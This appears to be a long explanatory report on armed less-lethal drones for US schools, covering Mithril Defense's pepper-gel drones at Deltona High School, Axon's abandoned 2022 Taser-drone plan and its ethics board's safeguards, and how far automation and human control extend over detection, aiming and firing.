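# Safety risks of AI-controlled less-lethal weapons in schools

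## What these weapons are and where automation enters

Less-lethal weapons are meant to incapacitate or deter people with a low chance of killing them. They include Tasers, pepper spray and rubber or sponge-tipped rounds, and police forces have carried most of them for decades. A few American schools are now installing small indoor drones that carry such weapons, so that a remote crew can confront a gunman before the police arrive. Deltona High School in Florida was the first, and began using its system in autumn 2026, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*.

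People fly these drones, according to Mithril Defense, the Texas company that sells them under the name Campus Guardian Angel. In Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), co-founder Bill King says that buyers often ask him whether artificial intelligence operates the drones, and that it does not. Automation has so far entered school security mainly through cameras that scan for guns. It could spread to flying, aiming and firing, and each task handed to a machine would change the risks to children.

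### The weapons

Conducted-energy weapons, the best known of which is the Taser, fire barbed probes attached to the unit by thin wires. Pulses of current through the wires make the person's muscles contract, so the person loses control of them and often falls. The current has to pass through the body between two probes, which on the usual models must land at least four inches apart. If one of them misses, the weapon does not incapacitate the person.

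Pepper spray inflames the eyes and airways, forcing the eyes shut and making the person cough and struggle for breath. Pepper gel is a thicker form meant to stick to its target and drift less onto bystanders, an advantage indoors. Kinetic impact projectiles are rubber, plastic or sponge-tipped rounds meant to hurt without penetrating the body.

Campus Guardian Angel's drones weigh about two pounds, and chief executive Justin Marston says they can ram an attacker at 60 miles per hour as a last resort, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*. At that speed, a drone carries roughly 325 joules, nearly three times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90 miles per hour. Strobes and sirens dazzle and distract, but they cannot stop a determined person, and everyone else in the corridor sees and hears them too.

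A "less-lethal" weapon is less likely to kill, but it still can. The outcome depends on where the weapon strikes, how long the exposure lasts, who is exposed and what that person hits when falling. Reuters counted more than 1,000 people who died through the end of 2018 after police shocked them with Tasers. The count doesn't show that the shock caused each death, but with so many deaths, nobody can promise that Tasers are safe. The manufacturer itself lists small and very thin people among those at higher risk. LaGrone's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reports that Campus Guardian Angel's leaders speak of "non-lethal distractors", but nobody can guarantee that pepper spray is non-lethal, let alone a drone that rams people.

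### The attacks they answer

The number of school shootings depends heavily on the definition. The K-12 School Shooting Database, maintained by the researcher David Riedman, counts every time someone fires a gun at a school or brandishes one with intent to harm, or a bullet hits school property, regardless of the time of day or the number of people hurt. It includes suicides, accidents, gang shootings and gunfire at evening sports games. By that definition, the yearly total peaked at 352 in 2023 and fell to 233 in 2025, when 148 people were killed or wounded, according to Facilities Dive. *Három gyerek és egy tanár halt meg Oregonban egy iskolai lövöldözésben* (444, 2026), a later report, gives totals of 235 for 2025 and at least 140 for 2026 by mid-October.

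Narrower definitions give far smaller counts. Education Week, a newspaper for schools, includes only shootings on school property, during the school day or a school event, in which gunfire injures someone other than the shooter. It had counted 13 for the year by late May, according to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026). A Washington Post tracker lists 435 shootings since the 1999 attack at Columbine High School, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

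A drone in a hallway could help in only some of the incidents in the wide count, which also includes suicides and stray bullets from the street. Its makers intend it for active shooters, who move through a building firing at people, and they stress how little time such attacks leave to respond. Marston says that most mass shootings end within two minutes and that he wants to cut response time to 15 seconds, from three to eight minutes, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026). He told CBS News that most school shootings last two to three minutes. These figures come from a seller, but Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant who considers the drones impractical, also told Blad that gunmen in past attacks had moved extremely fast.

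Marston traces the idea partly to Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School on 24 May 2022. The Justice Department's review found that officers killed him 77 minutes after the first of them arrived, according to American School & University's *Uvalde Review* (2024). Officers were already at the school when the 77 minutes began, though most people take that number as an argument for speed. K-12 Dive reported from the same review that officers switched from treating the gunman as an active shooter to treating him as a barricaded suspect while he went on killing. The review called the failure to push forward the most critical tactical failure of the response.

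So Uvalde is weak evidence for the value of a 15-second launch, but better evidence for sending something other than a person into the room first. Chris Curran, a professor of education policy at the University of Florida, raised that benefit in Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*. However, the Campus Guardian Angel drones cannot fly through a closed door, so somebody has to open it for them.

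### Eight steps from alarm to aftercare

Using a weapon on someone in a school involves eight steps. A designer can automate any one of them and leave the others to people, so the term "AI-controlled" means little unless the reader knows which steps are automated.

1. Detect. At Deltona a member of staff sees the threat and presses a panic button or uses an app. Software that recognises guns in camera images could raise the same alarm with nobody touching anything.

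2. Verify. Someone has to establish that the gun is real and that the person holding it is an attacker. In the company's control room in Austin, Texas, one crew member watches the school's cameras and picks the best angles, while others talk to teachers and pupils, according to Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters*. A machine could compare several camera views or listen for shots. It would still be estimating intent from appearances.

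3. Launch. Once the alarm sounds, a pilot in Austin releases the drone, as FindLaw describes it. Here automation is already on the market. Brecourt Solutions, another American maker of indoor security drones, advertises an automated take-off that can begin 0.2 seconds after detection, according to Centrum.cz's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?*.

4. Find the person. One member of the Austin crew tracks the attacker and a commander directs the pilots, who use the school's cameras, the drones' own cameras and a digital map. Dorn pointed out to Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once, so that the crew may struggle to fix a location before the gunman has left it. Software could follow a figure from one camera to the next. Brecourt's drone uses computer vision for a more modest job, to steady itself and keep its bearings indoors, and relies mainly on a human operator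 to fly it.

5. Authorise force. This is the decision that someone may hurt this person now. A machine could make it by rule, for instance by permitting gel whenever it detects both a raised gun and gunfire. At present people decide, though the company's account of which people has changed. In November 2025 The Washington Times (2025) reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise force. By October 2026 Marston's position was that the company would ask local police for permission but would not wait for it in an emergency, as Police1 reported.

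6. Aim. The pilot steers by live video. Tracking software could keep a nozzle or a flight path on a moving body, and would have to do so while other bodies cross in front of it.

7. Fire. The pilot releases the gel or flies the drone into the attacker. A machine needs only a signal to do the same.

8. Give aftercare. Someone has to rinse eyes, remove probes and check for head injuries and heart trouble. The pilots are more than 1,000 miles from Deltona, so this work falls to school staff, police and paramedics, who may have to wait until the building is safe. A drone can at most send them a location and a picture.

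This work takes many people. Each Austin crew has 11 members, including four pilots. King told Government Technology that the company was building four rooms and four crews to cover every school in Texas.

### Who decides, and how fast

Three terms describe how much control a person keeps over a weapon.

A weapon has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves that particular action. A drone that hovers in front of a gunman and sprays only when the pilot presses the trigger meets this definition. The school drones now in service work this way, according to their maker. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), in the drone trade press, calls the pilot's control over every use of force a meaningful safeguard.

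With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. No school is known to have such a weapon. If a camera in such a system detected a rifle in the cafeteria, a drone would take off, pick out the person holding the rifle and begin to spray. A guard at a screen would have a few seconds to press "stop", and the spraying would go ahead if the guard was looking at another screen.

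With full autonomy, the same drone would detect people, choose a target and spray without a guard or anyone else supervising. This might happen at night, or because the link to the control room had failed and the drone's designers had programmed it to continue.

A single system can mix these arrangements. Brecourt's drone can take off automatically and then fly under a human operator, so a person controls the flight but not necessarily the launch. A mistaken automatic launch is fairly harmless if the drone carries only a camera, but less so if the next steps follow quickly and the crew already assumes the alarm is real.

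The pressure to automate comes from the need for speed. Campus Guardian Angel aims to launch its drones within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. These are targets, and the drones have never flown in a real shooting. The times are also measured from the alert, not from the first shot. If a teacher needs ten seconds to recognise a gun, take cover and reach a button, a twelfth of a two-minute attack has passed before the alert. A camera that detects guns could recover some of that time. If the gunman is firing steadily, this may save lives, so the case for automation deserves serious consideration.

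Automating the take-off can save no more than five seconds on the company's schedule. To save more, a designer has to shorten verification or authorisation, when people judge whether the alarm is true, whether this is the right person and whether force is still necessary. Marston's statement that his crew will not wait for police approval in an emergency shows that the pressure to shorten these steps exists even without automation. One commenter in Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* preferred AI-controlled drones, arguing that they could respond faster and more precisely than remote pilots, but offered no evidence for the precision. However, King says that people find it reassuring to hear that AI does not operate the drones, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep its pilots.

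### What is different about a school

Police officers usually fire a Taser at one person from a short distance, with some view of who is behind that person. School drones launch from the places where bystanders are most numerous. At Deltona, which has about 1,800 pupils, the company put its drone boxes in the auditorium, the cafeteria, the gym and several classrooms, LaGrone reported. DroneXL raises the possibility that pupils will be running, that the digital map will leave out a recent renovation and that the pilot will be reading a blurred picture. It also raises the question of who is liable when the gel hits a fleeing pupil. Police1 and Central Florida Public Media described demonstrations at Deltona in which drones circled a dummy. These tested the flying but showed little about how the drones would perform in a corridor full of frightened children.

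A ten-year-old's face is about level with an adult's chest, so a shot aimed correctly at an adult attacker's chest can hit a child in the eyes if the child runs into its path.

Pupils are also hard to tell apart on video because they are close in age, they dress alike and most of them carry bags. A tracker that loses the attacker in a crowd has to pick him out again, and he may no longer be holding the gun. The gunman who killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018 dropped his rifle and left the building among fleeing pupils.

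The attacker is often a current or recent pupil. In October 2026 a 16-year-old killed three children and a teacher at his former school, Silver Rail Elementary School in Bend, Oregon, according to *Oregon school shooter attacked special education classroom, police say* (Brangham, 2026). Campus Guardian Angel plans for young attackers. Its director of tactical operations, Khristof Oborski, described to reporters how the crew would use the drone's radio to talk to a child walking down a corridor with a gun. These weapons can therefore hurt children even when the system works correctly and hits the intended person.

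The person with a gun is also not always the attacker. Deltona has a resource deputy and guardians, Florida's term for the armed staff who protect its schools. In Bend, 444 reported, a passer-by shot the 16-year-old in an exchange of fire. A camera system trained to detect guns could have flagged both the passer-by and the 16-year-old.

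## Axon's 2022 plan for Taser drones in schools

Axon Enterprise, the Scottsdale, Arizona, company that makes the Taser, announced a plan for armed drones in schools in June 2022, four years before Deltona began using its own. Axon paused the plan within days, as most of its outside ethics advisers resigned. A person would have flown the drone and fired the Taser, while software helped detect the attack and aim the weapon. The advisers had already spent a year working out which safeguards an armed police drone would need. Their list is a useful test for any weapon of this kind, including those flown by people.

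### From a police drone to a school drone

Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, had imagined such a drone in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* recounts the book's scenario, in which a gunman opens fire in a daycare centre. An algorithm that constantly monitors for gunshots locates the shots, a small drone drops into the room within a second, and another algorithm scans for muzzle flashes. Police then decide to fire the Taser remotely, all within two seconds of the first shot, which is hardly enough time to make that decision.

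In 2021 Axon told its AI Ethics Board that it was planning a Taser module for drones and robots, under the name Project ION. The board's 12 members included law professors, civil-liberties advocates and current or former police officials, and it could only advise. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed. The nine board members who resigned wrote this account, so it gives one side of the dispute. However, at least one of the nine must have voted for the project, because only eight members voted against it.

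The board deliberately considered only situations in which police would otherwise use a gun. Several members thought the weapon unfit for controlling protests or patrolling the border. A Taser of that period reached 25 feet at most, and officers usually had to stand closer to hit reliably. An officer who could not safely get that close to an armed person might have only a firearm left, and a Taser on a drone would offer an alternative. The members designed a pilot programme with every safeguard they thought necessary, then voted on whether Axon should go ahead with it. They voted eight to four against in May 2022, according to *Report on Axon's Project ION*, an overview from the Policing Project, the New York University centre that co-wrote the full account.

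On 2 June, nine days after the Uvalde shooting and less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it had formally begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. The board had briefly discussed school shootings but had never evaluated that use or proposed safeguards for it. Its members heard of the plan only that week, according to Associated Press reports in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. They wrote a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable", and Axon published it on Twitter.

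According to UAS Vision, Wael Abd-Almageed, an engineer on the board, then told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving, and Smith announced the pause afterwards, on Sunday 5 June. The resignation letter, the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), is dated 6 June. In it, the nine wrote that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings.

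Smith replied that they had left before Axon could hear or address their technical questions. Police Magazine reported that he also conceded that the company's passion had led it to move quickly. He said the delivery date he had announced expressed what could be possible, not a launch timeline. The announcement had promised a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024, without that qualification.

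### How the drone would have worked

The drones would have been kept in school ceilings behind covers that protected them from vandals. Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, compares the housing in Smith's concept video to a smoke detector. When a teacher pressed a panic button, a trained remote pilot would take control and use the school's cameras to find the gunman. The drone would carry a loudspeaker for giving orders and up to four Taser darts. Two darts have to hit, so a pilot with four could miss with two. If the darts failed, the pilot could ram the gunman with the drone. Axon wanted all this to take less than 60 seconds.

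Software would have helped with two of the eight steps from alarm to aftercare: detection and aiming. The chief executive of Fusus, whose network would link the cameras, described human and AI monitoring that could identify a threat before anyone fired a shot. Axon's imaging team would write targeting algorithms to assist the pilot. An approved human operator who had agreed to take legal and moral responsibility would decide whether to use force.

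Little of this existed in June 2022. Smith told the Associated Press that over the previous year Axon had made computer-generated pictures of the product and tested internally whether a flying drone could fire Taser darts. He acknowledged that the company might find the idea unworkable and abandon it.

### The board's safeguards and the ceiling drone

The board wrote its rules for police officers who would be at the scene. A drone in a school ceiling, controlled by a remote pilot, could easily meet some of these rules but could not meet at least one of them.

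The board required a person to decide on each use of the Taser. It ruled out autonomous firing and also standing instructions, such as an order to fire on every suspect who holds a firearm. A ban on autonomous weapons alone might not cover such an order, because a person gave it, but that person gave it in advance, without seeing whom the drone would target. In a school, the target could be the resource deputy running towards the shots with his gun drawn. A ceiling drone can satisfy the board's rule. Axon's promise of a human decision for every use of force seems to do so, though the company did not mention standing instructions.

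The members also wanted the weapon to meet minimum standards before anyone used it: high accuracy in different weather, controls against misfires and targeting errors, and protection against hackers. They declined to set exact benchmarks, which leaves a seller considerable room to claim that its drone meets the standards. Weather matters little in a school corridor, where the more important measures are how often a moving drone hits a running person with both darts and how often it hits somebody else. Axon announced the school drone before it had a working prototype, so it could not have known either rate. Hacking is probably a greater danger in schools than in the police pilot, because hundreds of drones connected to a network all year give an intruder more opportunity than one drone in the back of a police van.

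A firing lock-out would have kept the Taser from firing until a supervisor confirmed that the law and the agency's policy allowed it. If the policy permitted the weapon only against armed people, for instance, the supervisor would have to confirm that the suspect was armed. This would guard against an officer who misread the scene or ignored the policy. The supervisor could do this from a control room, but would see the same video as the pilot, so a blurred picture of a boy with a phone could mislead them both. A ten-second confirmation would also use up a sixth of Axon's 60-second target. Axon's own control system would have checked that the operator was an approved user and kept a log, but the company did not promise that a second person would have to agree before the Taser fired.

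Any software that helped aim the Taser would have to pass a public, independent audit for racial and other bias, because it might track some people less accurately than others without the operator noticing. Auditors can test the software wherever the pilot sits, so this rule poses no special difficulty for a ceiling drone. They would have to test it on children, though, because results from adults would be weak evidence of how well it tracks a nine-year-old in a crowd.

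A ceiling drone flown from off site would break the board's rule about where the operator must be. The board wanted officers to be on the scene, so that they knew what was happening around the target, and to have both the drone and the suspect in view before firing. It allowed an exception to the second requirement when keeping the suspect in view would endanger the officer, but none to the first. A deputy at the school could comply, but he would be flying the drone instead of going after the gunman, and a school without a deputy would have nobody to fly it. Campus Guardian Angel's pilots in Austin would also fail the on-scene requirement.

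After each use, the police agency would have to investigate and publish a report, and a public website would show the redacted video. This was meant to expose misuse that an agency might prefer not to disclose. A school system could do the same, although the video would need heavy editing because it would show many children. Axon's published principles required a recording of every use of force and a review by an oversight committee, but they did not require anyone to publish the result.

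Officers also had to try to calm the situation before using the drone, unless the suspect was an imminent threat. A gunman who is firing is always an imminent threat, so this rule would seldom apply in a school shooting. It would still protect a pupil who has brought a gun to school and is standing alone with it, the kind of case where a hasty pilot could do the most harm.

### Why the board split

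All 12 board members took the possible benefit seriously. American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the previous year. The four who voted for the pilot thought that a remote Taser could prevent a significant number of these deaths, and that the safeguards had reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities. Some of them gave particular weight to the condition that elected lawmakers approve it first. A trial would also have produced data on accuracy and outcomes, which the board wanted Axon to release.

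Axon later analysed the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings and estimated that police could likely have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of them, The Markup reported in 2023. It estimated that a better handheld Taser alone might prevent around 40 per cent, and the two together up to 72 per cent, so the drone would add about 32 percentage points. Axon did not share its analysis when The Markup asked about it, and a drone would not have worked every time police could have used one. But if drones prevented even 5 per cent of these shootings, they would save about 50 lives a year.

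The eight who voted no accepted that the drone might save lives and that Axon was willing to build in the safeguards, but they did not believe police agencies would reliably follow those safeguards. A policy works only if someone enforces it, and officers already use Tasers in ways their agencies' rules forbid. Qualified immunity protects officers from civil suits unless they have broken clearly established law, and when officers do lose, their employers almost always pay.

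The board had also designed its pilot for an ideal police agency, but the United States has some 18,000 agencies, and Axon would sell to others if the pilot succeeded. The company could vet the agencies but could hardly vet every officer they hired. A study that Friedman and colleagues cite found that in any given year Florida's agencies employed just under 1,100 officers whom another agency had previously fired. Competitors might also sell similar drones without a lock-out or an audit, which could put pressure on Axon to drop its own. However, the board recognised that a company as large as Axon might set a high standard if it came to market first.

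The board worried about the pilot's distance from the scene. A remote pilot sees people as figures on a screen. The decision to use force is also often shared by a team, which some scholars think weakens each member's sense of responsibility. American law judges police force by whether it was reasonable in the circumstances, including the danger to the officer. A pilot in another building is in no danger, so the board thought agencies might have to rewrite their rules on force.

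The minority was judging a small trial, while the majority was largely judging the market that a successful trial would open. Both had good reasons, but the majority's doubts seem more pressing for schools, because most school districts have even less experience supervising weapons than a small police agency does. The minority's main argument, that the drone could replace police gunfire, also does not carry over directly. A school drone is supposed to act before the police arrive, so its value lies in the victims it might save.

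### Whether Tasers lead police to use more force

Some board members feared that police would use force more often if they had a weapon with a low risk of death. Axon agreed to fund a review of the research, and Jennifer Doleac and Maya Mikdash finished it in December 2022, after the board had broken up. Most of the studies could not establish the effects of Tasers, but Friedman and colleagues summarise three that could.

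Researchers studied how Chicago police officers used force after the department gave them Tasers. The officers used Tasers where they had previously used intermediate force, little force or none, and did not use their firearms any less. Use of force rose by 10 per cent overall, though it fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.

The Las Vegas study was a randomised experiment in a training exercise. Officers used the Taser in place of intermediate and higher levels of force, as Axon would hope. But the officers knew that nobody in the exercise could hurt them, and frightened officers might choose differently.

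In the United Kingdom, officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts that included officers with Tasers than on shifts that did not. The researchers did not randomise which officers carried Tasers, so the difference may come from more aggressive officers signing up for Taser training first, not from the Taser itself. Most British officers carry no gun, so Tasers can replace little lethal force there.

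The Chicago study deserves the most weight for an American school, since it covers real police work in a city where officers carry guns. It gives some support to the fear that people use a less-lethal weapon in addition to a gun rather than instead of one, and to the hope that training can reduce this effect. All three studies concern police officers with handheld Tasers, so they are only indirect evidence of how a school would use a drone. The obvious risk is that a district buys drones to stop gunmen and later sends one to a fist fight. The board knew of reports that police had used Tasers on young children and on people in handcuffs. It wanted every agency to prohibit any use that the agency's policy did not expressly permit, but this rule would again depend on enforcement.

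### The objections to using it in schools, and Smith's replies

Even a perfectly supervised Taser drone might not stop a school shooter. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can reduce or block a Taser's effect. A pilot could aim for the legs, but they are a small, moving target, and both darts have to hit. If the Taser failed, Smith proposed ramming the gunman with the drone, which he said would "physically distract" him. Smith also said it could be a "good thing" if the gunman shot at the drone instead of at people. That is reasonable, but bullets that miss a small drone could hit children in the next room.

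Barry Friedman, a New York University law professor and a leading member of the board, called the idea "crackpot" because drones cannot fly through closed doors. He said the system would not work without a drone in every classroom. Smith replied on Reddit that the drones could travel through vents and perch on doors and walls near the ceiling. Axon later suggested cutting an opening in every door. But teachers lock classroom doors to keep a gunman out, and an opening large enough for a drone is also large enough for a rifle barrel. A flap that only the drone could unlock might solve this, but it would add another mechanism that has to work in an emergency.

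The cameras would have affected pupils every day, whether or not a shooting happened. The board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Research that Friedman and colleagues cite found that schools with more surveillance often use it to punish pupils for minor offences, and do not necessarily become safer. Suspensions rise, and suspensions go together with lower grades and lower rates of college attendance. Black pupils are four times as likely as others to attend a heavily monitored school. Axon replied that each school would own its cameras and decide when to share the footage, with police getting temporary access during an attack. This would limit what the police see, but a headteacher could still use the footage to catch pupils committing minor offences such as smoking.

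The former members also argued that the plan did not address the causes of mass shootings, above all the easy availability of powerful guns. If drones protected the classrooms, a gunman could attack a playground, a church or a supermarket. This objection is weaker than the others, because many schools have sprinklers even though sprinklers do nothing about the causes of fire. Smith made this comparison himself, claiming that systems to stop a shooter could cost no more than fire suppression. The comparison is flawed, however, because a Taser drone that goes off by mistake may injure a child, which is worse than being soaked by a sprinkler.

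Friedman also saw no reason to rush, since Axon itself estimated that the product was years away. Smith said he had spoken out because the police response at Uvalde had "catastrophically disappointed" him. He also said that in six months people would have forgotten the pain and would think only about what could go wrong. He denied trying to profit from the shootings, although Axon's share price rose on the news. He said the board's public criticism of him showed that it was "not a whitewash".

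### What Axon has built since

Axon remained interested after the pause. In September 2022 it set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises on a limited number of products a year. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. Some months after the pause, Smith announced partnerships with several drone makers at TaserCon, the company's conference in Las Vegas. In *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, The Record had expected him to revive the school plan there.

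By April 2023 Axon was describing less-lethal weapons on robots as an "early concept". That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones and ground robots for military and police use. Sky-Hero had already developed a distraction device that it said was as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. A foundation that promotes non-violence asked Axon's shareholders to vote to end the armed-drone work, which Axon defended. In September 2023 a spokesperson told The Markup that Axon had no such drone for sale, and that interest was highest in areas of public safety where one could save the lives of officers and the public. The spokesperson did not say whether any school district had asked for one.

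Axon did bring Sky-Hero's equipment to American police. *Axon Brings Sky-Hero Tactical Robotics Suite to U.S. Public Safety Agencies* (McNabb, 2025) describes a kit with an indoor drone that flies for 18 minutes, a ground robot and a camera on a pole. Officers use it to look inside a building before they enter. It can carry bright strobes, but McNabb mentions no Taser. Karl Schultz, who runs new Taser ventures at Axon, told her that officers with these tools fire fewer shots and no longer go in, but he gave no figures. Still, this use provides much of the distance between officers and an armed person that the board's minority wanted, without putting a weapon on the drone.

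One source suggests that the school plan survived. TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025), an interview summary, lists among its key points that Axon is developing autonomous Taser drones for schools, with police keeping authority over the use of force. This is weak evidence because the summary does not quote Isner on the point, and "autonomous" may refer only to how the drones fly.

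In his shareholder letter in Axon's 2025–2026 annual report (Axon, 2026), Smith discussed handheld Tasers, training and artificial intelligence but did not mention armed drones. He repeated Axon's goal of halving gun deaths between police and the public by 2033. The company has meanwhile spent heavily on unarmed drones. In November 2026 it announced a further $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, an American drone manufacturer, and an agreement to become Skydio's exclusive distributor to public-safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The two companies' joint programme sends drones to emergencies as first responders.

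Axon now also runs the Fusus network, which connects more than 300,000 community cameras, and sells software for handling emergency calls. It has most of the parts that the 2022 plan required, but lacks a proven Taser drone and a way to get the drone through closed doors. This doesn't show that Axon intends to arm a school drone, but the company would have much less left to build than in 2022.

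## The pepper-gel drones of Campus Guardian Angel

Mithril Defense has put into service armed drones that are kept inside schools in case of a shooting, which Axon only planned to do. Justin Marston and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, started the company in 2023. Its drones carry pepper gel instead of the Taser Axon planned to use. This makes the pilot's job a little easier, because gel only has to reach the face, while a Taser needs two darts to hit. Closed doors are as much of an obstacle for these drones as for Axon's.

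### From the alarm to the gunman

An activation starts with the panic button or phone app. In Florida, the system connects to the mobile panic alerts that state law already requires in public schools, according to the Florida Department of Education's *Guardian Angel Drone Pilot Program Launches in Three Florida School Districts* (2025). Marston said in Campus Safety's *Highland Park ISD Considers Drones for Active Shooter Prevention* that the alarm brings up the school's cameras and a map on the screens in Austin.

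The crew then has to judge whether the alarm is real. Magill (2025), in *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools*, reported that the crew would look through the school's cameras before sending a drone. Khristof Oborski, the director of tactical operations, described two more checks to The Colorado Sun (2026). The crew relies heavily on the school's resource officer and local police to confirm the threat, and it listens to the voice of the person who raised the alarm. If the caller is screaming, the crew treats the alarm as probably real, but if the caller sounds casual, it asks the officer to find that person and check.

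A frightened voice shows that a teacher believes there is a gunman, but the teacher may be wrong. A teacher hiding from a real gunman may also whisper. The company wants to launch within five seconds of the alert, which leaves almost no time for these checks, so the crew would probably have to launch first and verify while the drones were in the air.

The drones, which Mithril calls Black Arrows, sit charging in boxes mounted around the school. When someone in Austin presses a button, three fly out of the nearest box. The pilots wear goggles that show the drone's camera view. They also have a three-dimensional replica of the building, which the company makes with the software behind the video game Fortnite and overlays with the school's camera feeds. DroneXL reported that a battery lasts 10 to 15 minutes.

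The crew's response depends on whether the gunman is shooting. If he is not, the crew talks to him over the drone's two-way radio. The Washington Times described this as an order to drop the gun, followed by sirens, pepper and other measures if he refuses. If he is shooting people, the crew goes straight to gel or ramming, Oborski told Geo News. Marston has called ramming a last resort, but in Oborski's account it can come first.

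If the gunman shuts himself in a room the drones cannot enter, they guard the area until police arrive. Officers can then open the door and send a drone in ahead of them, as they might send a dog.

The company aims to launch a drone within five seconds, reach the gunman within 15 and incapacitate him within 60, which leaves ten seconds between launch and arrival. At 50 miles per hour, a drone covers more than 700 feet in ten seconds, so the crew would probably spend most of that time working out where the gunman is.

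The 60-second target matters more to the victims. Suppose an attack would last two minutes, the gunman fires at a steady rate and a teacher raises the alarm after ten seconds. If the crew incapacitates him 60 seconds after the alarm, he will have fired for 70 seconds, and the drones will have prevented about 40 per cent of the shots. If they also distract him so completely that he stops firing as soon as they arrive, they prevent nearly 80 per cent. Almost half of the possible benefit therefore depends on how well noise, light and gel distract a gunman before the drones incapacitate him, and nobody has measured that in a real attack.

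### The drone's weight, speed and payload

Published figures for the drone's weight differ, partly because the company seems to have changed the drone. The Washington Times reported four to six pounds in November 2025, while in 2026 Geo News reported about two pounds and The Colorado Sun reported 2.5 pounds. The 2026 figures probably describe the current model. At the same speed, a 2.5-pound drone hits with a quarter more energy than a two-pound one.

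DroneXL gave speeds of 30 to 50 miles per hour in corridors and up to 100 in open areas, while other reports say the drones ram people at 60 or 70. If all these figures are correct, the ramming speeds probably apply to large rooms and the open air, since they exceed the corridor speeds.

The reports also disagree about what the drones fire. In 2025, Marston's plans included flash-bang grenades and a pepper launcher. That November, the Volusia Sheriff's Office's *Volusia County Schools selected for pilot program using drone tech* (2025) described pepper-spray pellets. HPPR's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (2026), published in March, said the drones could shoot "powdered bullets". By May, Geo News was reporting that they fired no projectiles, and Oborski named the payload as JPX pepper gel.

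This looks like a change from projectiles to gel in early 2026, but two later accounts conflict with that. Blad wrote of pepper balls in the same month as Geo News, and LaGrone listed "pellet bangs" among the drones' devices in August. The difference matters because a pellet can injure an eye by impact as well as by irritation. Parents at Deltona cannot tell from these reports exactly what the drones there carry.

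### The crew and its authority to use force

Marston told Straight Arrow that the tactical commander who directs the pilots has at least ten years of hostage-rescue experience. The crew also includes a threat tracker, a camera operator and four liaisons, who talk to police officers, teachers and whoever raised the alarm.

Four pilots bring the crew to 11, the number Marston described in 2025. The five pilots Blad reported in 2026 would bring it to 12, the figure in The Washington Times. Some pilots come from drone racing and are as young as 18, according to DroneXL. Four pilots are enough to fly a wave of three drones with one pilot per drone, but they could not fly two waves at once that way.

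The company has moved towards letting its own crew decide when to use force. In April 2025 Marston told Magill that the company was still working out when the crew could use the weapons and who would take responsibility. He mentioned the licensing rules for private security guards, and said that some of his team had been sworn police officers. That November, the company's rule left the decision to a sworn school district officer. But by April 2026 its pilots reserved the right to act independently, though Marston said they would defer to police in most cases, DroneXL reported. In October he still did not intend to wait for police approval in an emergency, Police1 reported.

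Waiting for an answer from an officer who is running towards gunfire could use up much of the company's 60 seconds. But the drones are meant only for emergencies, so an exception for emergencies could cover almost every use. A sworn officer also answers to a public agency, while a commander in Austin answers to the company that sells the drones.

Axon's ethics board wanted a second person to confirm each use of a Taser, and the commander could fill that role for Mithril's drones. But the published descriptions of Mithril's system don't mention a firing lock-out that would prevent a pilot from spraying without the commander's agreement.

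The company's definition of an emergency also goes beyond shootings. Marston said the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a pupil pulled a knife, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. Two children fighting over a knife are close together and moving, so a pilot would find it very hard to spray only one.

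### What is automated

According to both founders, people fly the drones, aim them and decide whether to fire. AI's role in raising the alarm is less certain. DroneXL wrote that the drones stay dormant until a staff member presses a panic button or an AI-enabled camera detects a weapon. OECD's *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that the drones themselves use AI gun detection. That entry was generated automatically from a news article, so it is weak evidence about how the system works.

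A remark Marston made to Magill in 2025 probably explains the confusion. He said the company could learn of an attack through its own app or through "existing tech". Some schools already have cameras that detect guns, and such a camera could alert the company in Austin just as a panic button does. Central Florida Public Media, The Colorado Sun and Police1 all describe staff raising the alarm, and none mentions a gun-detecting camera at Deltona. Even in DroneXL's account, pilots take over as soon as the camera detects a weapon.

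It is likely that software can raise the alarm in schools that have it, and that people carry out every later step. A false detection could therefore still start a response by a crew trained to have drones in the air within five seconds.

### Where the drones are in use

Florida's state-funded pilot covers one high school each in Volusia, Leon and Broward counties. The state's announcement lists Broward and quotes its superintendent, though some accounts name Brevard instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted nine participating schools in July 2026, including five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Only Deltona was clearly using the drones by mid-October.

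| School or district | Status by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deltona High School, Volusia County, Florida | In use since autumn, with 39 drones planned |
| Amos Godby High School, Leon County, Florida | Installation under way in August; not confirmed as live |
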